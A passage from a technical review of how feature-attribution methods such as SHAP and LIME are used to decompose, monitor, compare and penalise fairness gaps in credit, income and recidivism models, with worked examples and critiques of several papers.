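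An auditor can calculate the total gap without any explanation, so the method adds only each feature's share of it. The experiment shows that a developer can move those shares from sex to its proxies while leaving the decisions almost unchanged. Begley and colleagues conclude that nobody can hide unfairness from this kind of explanation because the shares must still sum to the gap, but this reasoning applies only to the total.

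### Monitoring a model in use

Applying the identity also takes little extra computation, because a lender that already explains every decision can reuse those attributions for any pair of groups. Ghosh and colleagues' system, FairCanary, does this continuously for models in use. It sorts each group's predictions from lowest to highest, cuts them into equal bins, and compares matching bins, such as the top tenth of men with the top tenth of women. This can reveal differences that an overall average hides. As before, the gap in each bin is the sum of the differences in the features' average attributions within it.

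In a simulated example, a model predicted starting salaries for 20,000 job seekers a day from inputs that did not include gender. On the second day, a data error recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as having only a first degree, which lowered each of their predicted salaries by $20,000. The average gap between men's and women's predictions grew from a negligible $156 to $8,677 against women. Splitting this gap among the input features assigned most of it to education, which pointed to the faulty field. The ratio of women's to men's chances of a prediction above a given salary fell below the usual threshold of 0.8 only when that salary was $200,000, so a monitor that used a lower cut-off would have missed the error.

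The size of the drop is puzzling. According to the paper, a fifth of the simulated job seekers had postgraduate degrees, so the error should have lowered women's average by about $4,000. The diagnosis was still right, but the case was easy because only one input was broken and salary followed a simple formula. Ghosh and colleagues caution that other explanation methods might give different results, and that a gap measured without true outcomes only approximates the actual discrimination.

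### Splitting the gap by retraining

The methods so far explain one trained model. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) instead train a new model for every subset of the features and observe how the gap changes. They borrow from economists' work on income inequality and apply the Shapley value twice, first to groups and then to features.

In the first stage, the players are men and women. Let $v(S)$ be the model's true positive rate on the people in $S$, divided by 0.5, the rate that random guessing would achieve. With nobody included, $v$ is zero. The men's Shapley value is

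$$\varphi_M = \tfrac12\, v(M) + \tfrac12\,\bigl(v(M \cup W) - v(W)\bigr)$$

and the women's value $\varphi_W$ swaps the two letters. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\varphi_M - \varphi_W = v(M) - v(W)$$

The two values are therefore equal exactly when the true positive rates are equal. The same algebra works for approval rates, false positive rates and the other usual measures. For two groups, this stage mostly converts the gap into different units.

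The second stage divides each group's value among the features. The researchers retrain the model on each subset of features, calculate $\varphi_M$ and $\varphi_W$ each time, and apply the Shapley formula to the results. A feature's share of the gap is its contribution to the men's value minus its contribution to the women's.

They tested the procedure on all 48,842 records of the Adult (Census Income) dataset. The model averaged five standard classifiers and used four features: age, years of education, weekly hours and marital status. Men's value was 1.047 and women's was 0.565, a difference of 0.482. Since the baseline is 0.5, the gap in true positive rates is half that difference, or 24 percentage points. The model identified about 84% of the men who earned over $50,000 and 60% of the women who did.

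To check that such a gap is more than chance, the paper uses the statistic

$$Z = \frac{\hat\varphi_M - \hat\varphi_W}{\sqrt{4\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_M}+\frac{1}{n_W}\right)}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the true positive rate for both sexes together, and $n_M$ and $n_W$ are the numbers of high-earning men and women in the test data. The 4 comes from dividing the rates by 0.5. Without that scaling, this is the ordinary test for a difference between two proportions. With 2,862 men and 501 women, $Z$ is about 12.6, far above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.407 to 0.557, or 20 to 28 percentage points.

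A second test checks whether each feature's share differs from zero. Its uncertainty is harder to derive because the models for different feature subsets make predictions about the same people and their errors are correlated. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues give a formula for it. Computing the formula took 8 minutes on one node of a supercomputer, while the usual alternative of resampling the data 1,000 times took 78 to 99 minutes for each way of dividing the gap. Both tests treat the trained models as fixed, so the intervals leave out any variation from retraining.

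### Four rules for sharing the same gap

The Shapley value is one of several rules that divide a total completely. Equal surplus, for example, gives each feature the gap that it produces alone, then divides whatever remains equally among all the features. The consensus value is the average of Shapley and equal surplus. The least squares prenucleolus chooses shares so that, across all subsets, the difference between a subset's result and the sum of its members' shares varies as little as possible. These are the shares of the gap in the census data:

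| Rule | Age | Education | Weekly hours | Marital status | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.430 | 0.067 | 0.281 | −0.296 | 0.482 |
| Least squares prenucleolus | 0.409 | 0.076 | 0.288 | −0.292 | 0.481 |
| Consensus | 0.624 | −0.043 | 0.250 | −0.349 | 0.482 |
| Equal surplus | 0.817 | −0.152 | 0.218 | −0.402 | 0.481 |

The feature contributions sum to about 0.48 under all four rules, but age's contribution ranges from 0.409 to 0.817, and education widens the gap under two rules and narrows it under the other two. Sampling error can't explain the spread for age, whose 95% interval is 0.366 to 0.493 under Shapley and 0.707 to 0.928 under equal surplus. The choice of rule therefore matters more than the size of the test data.

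A fifth rule, the solidarity value, halves the gap itself to 0.241 and assigns 0.131 to age. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues take a majority vote among the five rules on whether each feature's share differs from zero. Age, weekly hours and marital status pass, but education does not. The vote is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because every rule uses the same models and the same people, and the consensus value is an average of two of the other rules. The vote also doesn't show how large each share is.

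Shapley and equal surplus can divide the same gap differently. Suppose a model has a gap of 12 points only when it uses both features A and B, and adding a third feature, C, never changes the gap. Shapley gives A and B 6 points each and C nothing. Equal surplus gives each feature 4 points, because no feature produces a gap alone and the rule divides the whole 12 equally. Most auditors would want C to receive nothing, which is a reason to prefer Shapley, although equal surplus requires far fewer models when there are many features. But that preference depends on a view of how to divide credit fairly, because the data determine only the gap for each subset of features, and someone still has to choose how to turn those gaps into shares.

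### Marital status

Under all four rules, marital status offsets the gap. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues contrast their results with *Explaining contributions of features towards unfairness in classifiers* (Pelegrina, Siraj and colleagues, 2024), which they say identified proxies such as marital status as the main source of the gap. The earlier paper does report that, on the same census data, the marital status and relationship features contributed most to the unfairness between men and women.

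The two studies measured different things. Pelegrina and colleagues used ten features, including relationship, and a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. For their measure, they added the gap in true positive rates to the gap in false positive rates, ignoring the direction of each. They left sex out of the training data and used it only to compare the groups afterwards.

This last difference probably explains the change of sign. *Shapley meets Rawls* defines its classifier as a function of the features and the protected attribute, which suggests that every model had sex as an input. In the data, about one woman in ten earns over $50,000, compared with three men in ten. A model given sex and age might therefore predict a high income for most older men and hardly any women. Adding marital status would help it identify some of the high-earning women it had missed. A model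 that isn't given sex can use marital status as a proxy for it, so adding marital status creates a gap.

The equal surplus shares support this reading. Under that rule, the difference between two features' shares equals the difference between the gaps each feature produces alone. Age has a share of 0.817 and marital status −0.402, so the gap in true positive rates must be about 61 percentage points larger for the age model than for the marital status model. A model that used only age would treat a man and a woman of the same age identically and could hardly produce such a gap, but one that also used sex easily could.

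Amri-Jouidel and colleagues misleadingly describe marital status as penalising men. Converted back into true positive rates, the Shapley contribution of marital status is about 31 of the 84 percentage points in the men's rate and 46 of the 60 in the women's. It therefore helps the model identify high earners of both sexes, especially women. If sex was an input, one paper measures what marital status adds to a model that already uses sex, and the other measures what it adds to a model that does not.

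### After an equalized-odds correction

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues then adjusted the model's predictions using Hardt and colleagues' method for achieving equalized odds. The difference between the men's and women's values fell from 0.482 to 0.047 (95% interval −0.028 to 0.122), and no feature's share differed significantly from zero under any of the rules. Under the Shapley rule, age's share fell from 0.430 to 0.018, and the share for marital status rose from −0.296 to 0.019.

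The gap narrowed mostly because the model recognised fewer high-earning men. The published values imply that the men's true positive rate fell from about 84% to 69%, while the women's rose from 60% to 66%. In the test data, the model recognised roughly 450 fewer high-earning men and 30 more high-earning women. The shares don't show this because they describe only the difference between the groups.

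Closing a gap does not necessarily make each feature's share small. Begley and colleagues corrected their network by training a second one to adjust its outputs. In the corrected model, marital status and several other features still had effects, but sex and relationship almost exactly cancelled them. The results probably differ because Amri-Jouidel and colleagues corrected the model retrained for each subset of features, which removes the gap that each feature could produce. Their theorem guarantees equal contributions from each feature only when the fairness criterion holds for all of those models.

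### From contributing to causing

Removing a feature can change the gap by more or less than the feature's share, so the share is not necessarily the part of the gap that the feature causes, or a reliable guide to which features to remove. In the loan example, if shares predicted the effect of removal, dropping postcode would leave a gap of 3.5 points and dropping income would leave 5.5. Suppose the lender drops one feature and retrains the model to match the old scores as closely as it can. The gap is then 2.6 points without postcode and 7.5 without income. The gap without income is this large because northern applicants more often have high incomes, and the retrained model uses postcode as a partial substitute for income.

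Removing features sometimes narrows the gap. When Pelegrina and colleagues dropped marital status and relationship from the census model, the error rates of men and women moved much closer together, although the researchers did not check how much accuracy the model lost. *FairSHAP* (2025) uses Shapley values to choose which values in the training data to modify, and reports smaller gaps in several fairness measures after small changes to the data. In both cases, the evidence of improvement is the gap measured afterwards. The shares were only a guide to what to try, and for the census data they could have led to opposite choices. An auditor with the results of *Shapley meets Rawls* would expect dropping marital status to widen the gap.

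*On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) also notes that splitting a gap among features ignores how the features causally affect one another. If women have lower incomes because employers promote them less often, an explanation of a model that uses income but not promotion history will attribute the gap to income. Adding promotion history to the model might shift part of income's share to that feature, although nothing about the women or their employers has changed.

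Assigning part of the gap to the right feature does not identify its cause. In the simulation with under-reported income, the method assigned the gap to reported income because the records were wrong, and correcting them would have made the model both fairer and more accurate. Lundberg points out that the split would look the same if women really did earn less. The auditor would need payslips or tax records to distinguish the two cases.

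Whether to remove a feature is also partly a moral question. Begley and colleagues suggest comparing its share of the gap with its contribution to accuracy, which shows how much accuracy the lender would lose but not whether the feature is a legitimate basis for decisions. The question is harder for Pelegrina and colleagues' model, which was trained on COMPAS data to predict reoffending. Age contributed most to the model's gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants. In their data, 66% of defendants under 25 reoffended, compared with 24% of those over 45, and the younger group was 70% Black, compared with 42% of the older group. Removing age would probably narrow the racial gap, but it would also raise the predicted risk of older defendants, including older Black defendants, who reoffend much less often than the young.

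## Comparing explanations between groups and training on the difference

Many auditors compare explanations between groups rather than dividing a difference in outcomes among features. They explain a sample of decisions in each group, average each group's explanations, and compare the averages. This can show that a model relies on different inputs for men and women even when it approves them at the same rate. Developers have also penalized the difference in explanations during training, so the model learns to keep it small. Whether this makes a model fairer depends on how they define the difference, and the current definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

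### One audit with three explanation methods

Papanikou and colleagues ran this kind of audit on three datasets, each used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. One was Adult, and the others came from 2023 census surveys of California (203,278 people) and Louisiana (20,970). They trained a random forest on each dataset and explained its predictions with LIME, SHAP and DiCE, a program that generates counterfactual explanations. For each group and type of outcome, such as true positives or false negatives, they explained the predictions for 100 people, or 50 in the smaller Louisiana dataset.

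The fairness criterion determined whose explanations they compared. For demographic parity, they applied LIME and SHAP to people the model predicted to be high earners. For equal opportunity, they kept only those who actually were high earners, and for equalized odds they also examined the false positives. They applied DiCE to people the model predicted to be low earners, because it generates counterfactuals, which require an unfavourable decision to reverse.

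The table shows how the role of sex differed between men and women. For LIME and SHAP, it gives the average contribution of sex for men minus the average for women, among predicted high earners. For DiCE, it shows how much more often counterfactuals changed sex for women than for men, among predicted low earners.

| Dataset | Gap in positive rate | LIME | SHAP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.014 | 43 points |
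| California | 0.108 | 0.116 | 0.076 | 10 points |
| Louisiana | 0.256 | 0.216 | 0.194 | 16 points |

All three methods indicate that the models favoured men. LIME's figure for Adult is nine times SHAP's, but the two may use different scales, so this does not mean that LIME detected nine times as much bias. Only SHAP's contributions have to add up to the difference between a person's score and the average score. Ranking the datasets by the size of the difference is a safer comparison, but the rankings also differ. Adult has the largest difference according to DiCE, the second largest according to LIME and the smallest according to SHAP.

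The results for race were even less consistent. The Adult model predicted a high income 9.9 percentage points more often for White people than for Black people. LIME's contributions from race differed by only 0.002, while SHAP's differed by 0.092 in favour of Black people. Yet counterfactuals changed race 66 percentage points more often for Black people than for White people. An auditor could check whether those changes were necessary by restoring each person's own race in the counterfactual and running the model again.

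Small samples may explain some of the differences. In Louisiana, DiCE gave a 16-point difference for sex among all predicted low earners, but only 2 points each among the false negatives and the true negatives, although every predicted low earner is one or the other. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of such a difference can reach 10 points.

The LIME and SHAP figures also cover only predicted high earners, so they leave out the people whom bias is most likely to have harmed, such as a woman whose sex lowered her score enough to change the prediction. Nor are these differences shares of the fairness gap, because calculating those shares requires averages over everyone in each group.

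Papanikou and colleagues tested the explanations by replacing 500 people's features with average values, starting with the features each method ranked highest. The predicted probability fell faster than when they replaced features in random order. This is evidence that the methods identify features the model uses, but it does not test whether the differences between groups are accurate.

### How averages hide a difference

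Auditors also have to decide whether to average the contributions themselves or their absolute values. Suppose a person's sex adds 6 points to every man's score and subtracts 6 from every woman's. The average contribution is +6 for men and −6 for women, a difference of 12. The average absolute contribution is 6 for both, so comparing absolute values shows no difference. Papanikou and colleagues saw this pattern in LIME's explanations of the Adult model. Sex had almost the same average absolute contribution for men and women, but women's contributions were mostly negative.

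Averaging contributions with their signs creates a different problem. If a feature adds 6 points to half of the women's scores and subtracts 6 from the other half, its average contribution is zero, even though it changes every woman's score. An auditor can avoid both problems by comparing the whole distribution of contributions in each group.

### Deleting the protected attribute

When an audit shows that a model relies on sex, the obvious response is to delete sex from the data and retrain. Papanikou and colleagues did this for all three datasets.

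| Dataset | Gap in positive rate, with sex | Without sex | Gap in true positive rate, with sex | Without sex | Accuracy, with sex | Without sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.093 | 0.063 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| California | 0.108 | 0.064 | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Louisiana | 0.256 | 0.129 | 0.195 | 0.043 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Deletion halved the gap in positive rates in Louisiana but hardly changed it on Adult. The published test statistics imply a standard error of about 0.01 for each Adult gap, so the fall of 0.013 there may be partly noise. The difference between the datasets probably comes from their proxies for sex. In Adult, sex correlates strongly with marital status, occupation and "relationship", a feature the other two datasets lack. In California and Louisiana, it correlates mainly with occupation. After the deletion, marital status and relationship contributed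 more to the Adult model's predictions.

Papanikou and colleagues call this shift induced discrimination. Deleting race had similarly uneven effects. The racial gap in positive rates fell from 0.261 to 0.155 in Louisiana but rose slightly on the Adult dataset, from 0.099 to 0.102. Deletion is therefore worth trying, but an auditor has to measure the gap again afterwards.

### The burden of changing a decision

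Counterfactuals allow another comparison, which is how far people in each group are from a favourable decision. The burden on a group is the average distance between its refused members and their counterfactuals:

$$\text{Burden}(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x \in G} c(x, x')$$

Here $G$ is the set of refused people in the group, $x'$ is the counterfactual for person $x$, and $c$ measures distance. Suppose a lender requires an income of £40,000 and approves half of each group. If refused applicants earn £38,000 on average in one group and £30,000 in the other, the burdens are £2,000 and £10,000, even though the approval rates are equal.

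For predicted low earners in the Adult data, Papanikou and colleagues measured a burden of 3.91 for men and 5.11 for women, and 4.05 for White people and 5.62 for Black people. The difference between men and women was smaller in California (3.53 for men and 3.91 for women) and Louisiana (4.14 and 4.34). The paper describes the burden as consistently larger for women and Black people, but among high earners in Louisiana whom the model wrongly predicted to be low earners, the burden was larger for men (3.62) than for women (3.20).

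These distances have no natural unit, and they don't measure what a person would have to do. The researchers let DiCE change any feature, including sex and race. On Adult, counterfactuals for women changed sex far more often than those for men, so part of the women's extra burden may be the change of sex itself. These changes are useful evidence of bias in the model, but they don't give the women advice they could follow.

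Burden can also rise when a lender treats a group better. Suppose three refused women earn £39,000, £39,000 and £20,000, and the lender requires £40,000. They need another £1,000, £1,000 and £20,000, an average of about £7,300. If the lender lowers the requirement for women to £38,000, it approves two of them, and the third now needs another £18,000. The burden has more than doubled, although every woman is better off. An auditor should therefore report burden together with the approval rate.

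### Predicting group membership from attributions

Comparing averages one feature at a time can miss differences that appear only in combinations of features. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, proposed a test of the full set of attributions. Let $\mathcal{S}(f,X)$ be the list of Shapley values that explains model $f$'s output for a person with features $X$, and let $Z$ be the person's group. A model satisfies Equal Treatment if

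$$\mathcal{S}(f,X) \perp Z$$

which means that the list has the same distribution in both groups, so nobody could learn anything about a person's group from it.

To test this, Mougan and colleagues train a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from the attributions, leaving out any attribution to the protected attribute. They train the original model on one third of the data and the inspector on another third, then measure the inspector's AUC on the rest. An AUC of 0.5 means the inspector distinguishes the groups no better than chance. For comparison, they also train inspectors on the model's predictions alone, which tests demographic parity.

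They applied the test to four prediction tasks based on American census data. These are some of the results:

| Prediction | Groups compared | AUC from attributions | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | White and Black | 0.613 | 0.570 |
| High income | Asian and Other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
| Employment | Other and Black | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Long commute | Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
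| Same address as last year | Asian and Mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |

With groups assigned at random, the AUC from attributions was 0.501. In the last three rows, the attributions contain a good deal of information about race, although the predictions contain almost none. The inspector can also show which features indicate group membership, and education was prominent among them for the income model.

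The AUC from this test depends on the inspector as well as the model. When Mougan and colleagues tried seven kinds of inspector on the same income model, the AUC ranged from 0.634 for a decision tree to 0.821 for logistic regression. A low AUC may therefore only reflect a weak inspector.

The test also does not measure how much a feature matters. In a linear model, each feature's attribution is its value, shifted and rescaled. A capable inspector can undo the rescaling, so a feature with a tiny weight can reveal a person's group just as well as one with a large weight. A linear model therefore satisfies Equal Treatment only if the inputs it uses, taken together, are unrelated to group, and few useful models of income or credit could meet that standard.

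### Comparing similar people

A lender that applied one income rule to everybody would fail Equal Treatment if incomes differed between groups. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by calling a model procedurally fair if similar people in different groups receive similar explanations. This definition replaces one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018), who measured a procedure's fairness as the share of people who considered every input fair to use. Wang and colleagues object that surveys are expensive and that a model may receive an objectionable input without using it unfairly.

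Their measure, $GPF_{FAE}$, selects pairs of people, one from each group, who are as alike as possible. It explains the model's prediction for each person, usually with SHAP, and computes the distance between the two groups' sets of explanations. Popoola and Sheppard describe this distance as the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions instead of only averages. A permutation test then randomly reassigns the explanations to the groups many times to determine how often chance alone would produce a distance this large. A follow-up paper, *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), explains that values near 1 indicate similar explanations and therefore a fairer process.

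Wang and colleagues tested the measure on one synthetic and eight real datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. According to Popoola and Sheppard, the results showed that procedural and outcome fairness are separate properties, since a model can have both, either one alone, or neither.

Matched pairs and Equal Treatment can lead to opposite conclusions. In the earlier lending example, the model ignores race and approves exactly the applicants with northern postcodes, who make up 80% of one group and 20% of the other. An inspector given the attribution to postcode has an AUC of 0.8, so the model clearly violates Equal Treatment. But two applicants who match on every feature except race have the same postcode and therefore identical attributions, so the matched-pair measure detects no unfairness.

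Popoola and Sheppard offer a general condition that explains the conflict. For an explanation $E(X)$ and a protected attribute $A$, they require

$$P\bigl(E(X) \mid X_{\text{rel}}, A=a\bigr) = P\bigl(E(X) \mid X_{\text{rel}}, A=b\bigr)$$

where $X_{\text{rel}}$ contains the features that are relevant to the task, excluding the protected attribute and its proxies. If no feature counts as relevant, this becomes Equal Treatment. If all the inputs except race count as relevant, it is close to the matched-pair test. The verdict on the lender therefore depends on whether postcode is a legitimate basis for lending.

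### Searching for subgroups

The tests so far compare groups that the auditor has already named. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (Chang, Fishman and Neel, 2024) instead searches for subgroups in which a feature is unusually important or unimportant. The paper is motivated by an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. Suppose teachers steer bright students towards mathematics in a minority group and towards finance in the majority. A model that selects finance students will find most of the bright students overall but miss those in the minority, because studying finance has a different meaning in that group.

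For feature $j$ with attribution $\phi_j(x)$, Chang and colleagues define the disparity in subgroup $g$ as

$$\left|\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_x g(x)\,\phi_j(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \phi_j(x)\right|$$

Here $g(x)$ is a person's degree of membership between 0 and 1, $|g|$ is the total membership and $n$ is the number of people in the dataset. A biracial person could belong half to each of two groups. Subgroups may combine any number of protected attributes, so there are far too many to check one by one. The researchers use an optimisation algorithm to find the subgroups with the largest disparities, then measure those disparities again on people left out of the search. In about half of their comparisons, combinations of attributes revealed larger disparities than any single attribute.

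In the COMPAS data, the number of prior offences was far more important for a subgroup, about 9% of the training data, that consisted largely of Native American and African American men. The model's accuracy was about 1% lower for this subgroup than for everyone, and its false positive rate about 1% higher. When Chang and colleagues trained a separate model for the subgroup, its false positive rate fell by 7.5% and its accuracy rose by 7%. Removing prior offences as a feature instead reduced the disparities moderately but noticeably worsened the predictions. The researchers suggest that police may treat these men differently, which would distort the record of either prior offences or reoffending.

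Some of the disparities are less alarming than they sound. In one census dataset, the average LIME importance of age was 225 times greater in one subgroup than in the population. But the population average was close to zero, perhaps because positive and negative contributions cancelled, so almost any subgroup average would have produced a large ratio. A disparity may also favour the subgroup. Education had an average SHAP value of 0.15 in a mostly Asian American subgroup and 0.023 in the population, and the model predicted a high income 17 percentage points more often for the subgroup.

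Chang and colleagues say that a disparity in feature importance does not guarantee a fairness gap, although the two often occurred together in their data. When they searched COMPAS for the subgroup with the most unequal false positive rate, the largest SHAP disparity in that subgroup was 0.06. When they searched for SHAP disparities directly, they found a different subgroup with a disparity of 0.40, so neither search can replace the other.

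### Equal attributions and equal outcomes

Mougan and colleagues proved that Equal Treatment implies demographic parity. Shapley values sum to the output minus a constant, so if the full list of attributions has the same distribution in both groups, the output must too. This guarantee doesn't hold when features are compared only one at a time. Groups with equal outcomes may still have different attributions.

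Suppose a lender gives 10 points for a high income and 10 for high savings, and approves anyone with more than 15 points. Two groups of 100 apply:

| Applicant | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High income and high savings | 50 | 0 |
| High income only | 0 | 50 |
| High savings only | 0 | 50 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 |

With all 200 applicants as background data, a high value for income or savings has an attribution of +5 and a low value has −5. In both groups, half the applicants have +5 for income and half have −5, and the same is true for savings. A feature-by-feature audit therefore finds no difference between the groups, even though the lender approves half of group 1 and nobody in group 2.

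Logistic regression would also fail as an inspector, with an AUC of 0.5, because no weighted sum of the two attributions separates the groups. A decision tree could separate them perfectly by checking whether the two attributions have the same sign. Explaining the approvals instead of the scores would also expose the problem. Each feature's average attribution is then 0.125 in group 1 and −0.125 in group 2, and the two differences of 0.25 add up to the whole gap of 50 percentage points. An auditor studying approval rates should therefore explain the approvals.

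Equal outcomes do not guarantee equal attributions either. If everyone in group 1 has a high income and low savings, and everyone in group 2 has the reverse, they all score 10, but you can tell each person's group perfectly from their attributions. The model applies one formula to everybody, and the attributions differ only because the groups have different inputs. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that when such opposite effects cancel, the model still subjects people to different, biased decision logic because of their group. That conclusion goes too far in this case and in a similar example that Mougan and colleagues use.

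Because Equal Treatment implies demographic parity, it conflicts with equalized odds whenever demographic parity does. If repayment rates differ between groups, even a model that predicted repayment perfectly would fail Equal Treatment.

### Penalising the difference during training

A developer can add a measure of unequal explanations to the quantity that the model minimises in training:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{difference in explanations}$$

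The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to reduce the difference. The result depends on which difference the developer penalises. When Begley and colleagues penalised the influence of sex, the share of the gap attributed to sex fell to zero, but almost the entire gap remained. Dimanov and colleagues (2020) likewise lowered the importance of a protected attribute and, as Wang and colleagues report, found that the model remained unfair.

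Recent methods penalise differences across all the features. Germino and colleagues (2025), whose work Popoola and Sheppard review, explain each person twice, once with the protected attribute set to each value. Their measure, EDiff, adds up the average absolute changes in the attributions:

$$\text{EDiff} = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j(x_i \mid A=0)-\phi_j(x_i \mid A=1)\bigr|$$

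For the lender that uses only postcode, EDiff is zero, because changing an applicant's race does not affect the decision. A penalty on EDiff alone would leave the approval rates at 80% and 20%. For the college model that uses sex to correct the SAT's underprediction of women's grades, EDiff is 0.28 grade points, and the penalty would tend to remove the correction.

Germino and colleagues avoid the first problem by also penalising the gap in positive rates. The rest of their loss is based on the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model finds. Across nine datasets and many weightings of the three aims, their method gave the best trade-off 59% of the time, nearly 3.5 times as often as the next best method.

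Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023) instead penalise distances between the model's internal representations of people in different groups who have the same true outcome. They measure these distances both before and after masking the features that matter most to each prediction. According to Popoola and Sheppard, this improved both outcome fairness and explanation fairness. Wang and colleagues point out that the explanation measures in that work compare the quality of the explanations for each group, not how the model decides.

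Popoola and Sheppard's own method, FairX, uses Integrated Gradients. It explains each person relative to the average member of each group with the same true outcome, and penalises the model when the resulting explanations differ. For a linear model with weights $w$, they give the penalty for outcome $y$ as

$$\bigl\| w \odot (b_{y,1}-b_{y,0}) \bigr\|_2^2$$

where $b_{y,1}$ and $b_{y,0}$ are the two groups' average feature values and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Suppose a model gives 2 points for each £1,000 of income and 10 for a northern postcode. Among applicants who repay, group 1 earns £5,000 more on average and is 40 percentage points more likely to live in the north. Income adds $(2 \times 5)^2 = 100$ to the penalty and postcode adds $(10 \times 0.4)^2 = 16$. Training would therefore reduce the weight on income first, even if income is the more legitimate basis for a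 loan.

On four datasets, FairX reduced the difference in explanations by 65% to 83% compared with ordinary training, while its F1 scores and gaps in true positive rates remained competitive. Some of that reduction is expected, because FairX trains the model to minimise this difference. In a separate comparison on COMPAS, penalising only unequal outcomes increased the difference in explanations by 14%, while penalising both unequal outcomes and differences in explanations reduced it by 24%. COMPAS is one of the four datasets, so the 24% is hard to reconcile with the 65% to 83% range unless the two comparisons used different settings or measures.

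Developers can also correct a model without a penalty term. Wang and colleagues identify the features whose attributions differ significantly between matched people, then either remove those features or reduce the model's reliance on the protected attribute. In their experiments, both approaches improved procedural and outcome fairness but slightly reduced performance.

Another approach is to keep sex in the training data, so that the model does not rely on proxies for it instead, and then average the model's outputs for each applicant as a man and as a woman. The method of Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) has a related aim. According to Mougan and colleagues, it uses Shapley values to detect and cancel the protected attribute's influence after training, but relies on assumptions about cause and effect in the data. Any such method has to separate the influence that a protected attribute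 should not have from associations that the law permits.

### Attention to neckties in image models

In image models, a developer can reduce unfairness without changing the explanations. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues, in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, trained a neural network to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities. They selected the training images so that smiling was correlated with wearing a necktie. The necktie served as the protected attribute because it can reveal that a person is male. They then applied several debiasing methods and produced saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced each prediction. They mainly measured the share of total influence inside a rectangle around where a necktie would be.

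Adjusting the threshold for a positive prediction did not change the maps, because it does not change the network. Further training with a fairness objective generally moved influence away from the necktie area. One such method, which optimises equalized odds directly, came closest to meeting that criterion. Two methods designed to stop networks relying on irrelevant marks in images also reduced the influence of the necktie area and brought the model closer to equalized odds, with some loss of accuracy, although neither has a fairness objective.

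Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that fairness and attention to the protected attribute are related in both directions. Their results support this for methods that change the network, but not for threshold adjustment. For example, a lender can equalise two groups' approval rates by setting different pass marks, while every attribution for the underlying score stays the same. The test was also favourable because a necktie occupies a predictable part of the picture. A rectangle could not isolate age or skin colour in the same way.

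## How attributions vary when the model stays the same

Every comparison of attributions between groups assumes that the attributions would come out much the same if somebody calculated them again. They may not, even when nobody has touched the model. LIME and SHAP already disagreed about the role of sex in the census data. A change of method is one of four things that can alter the attributions for a fixed model:

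| What changes | Why the attributions change | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| The run | The software samples at random | Overlap between two runs' top features, or correlation between their rankings |
| The background data | SHAP measures each effect against different reference cases | The change in each attribution, or in the ranking |
| The method | Different methods calculate different quantities | Agreement on the top features, their ranks and their signs |
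| The case, very slightly | The model, or only the explanation, changes sharply nearby | Change in the explanation divided by change in the case |

Retraining the model is a separate source of variation. *The Attribution Impossibility* points out that a feature ranking can describe one model faithfully and still fail to replicate after retraining.

### Repeated runs

LIME draws new altered copies of the case each time it runs, so it fits its linear model to different data. It also usually selects features one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with the outputs of the model being explained. Each next feature is the one most correlated with whatever is still unexplained. If two features are nearly tied, a new set of copies can reverse their order, which affects every later selection.

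In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on a random forest's prediction for a single case from a breast cancer dataset. Each run used 1,000 perturbed copies of the case and selected five features. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order changed between runs.

Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by weighted regression, has a similar source of noise because it usually evaluates the model on only a random sample of the feature sets. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) repeated the calculation 250 times for one prediction on census data and found that nearly all of the error was random variation between runs rather than bias. They also proved that, for a slightly modified version of the method, the variance falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of sampled sets, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples.

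Researchers measure agreement between runs in several ways. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two runs rank the features identically and −1 when the rankings are reversed. Kendall's W, which *BayLIME* (2020) uses, summarises agreement among many runs on a scale from 0 to 1. The Jaccard index compares two lists of top features by dividing the number of features they share by the number that appear in either, so two top-three lists that share two features score 2/4, or 0.5.

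The variation between repeated explanations can also be small. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained a random forest's prediction for each of 120 people in the Adult data several times. Between repeats, age's share of the total attribution typically moved by 0.09 percentage points with Kernel SHAP and 0.44 with LIME. The median rank correlation between repeats was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and each method typically returned the same top three features each time.

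LIME's noise was therefore about five times as large, but Kernel SHAP used more model evaluations. It used 60,000 per explanation (1,500 feature sets, each averaged over 40 background cases), while LIME used 5,000. Patel's LIME runs were probably steadier than those on the breast cancer data because they used five times as many copies and kept all 12 features instead of selecting a few.

### Estimating and reducing sampling noise

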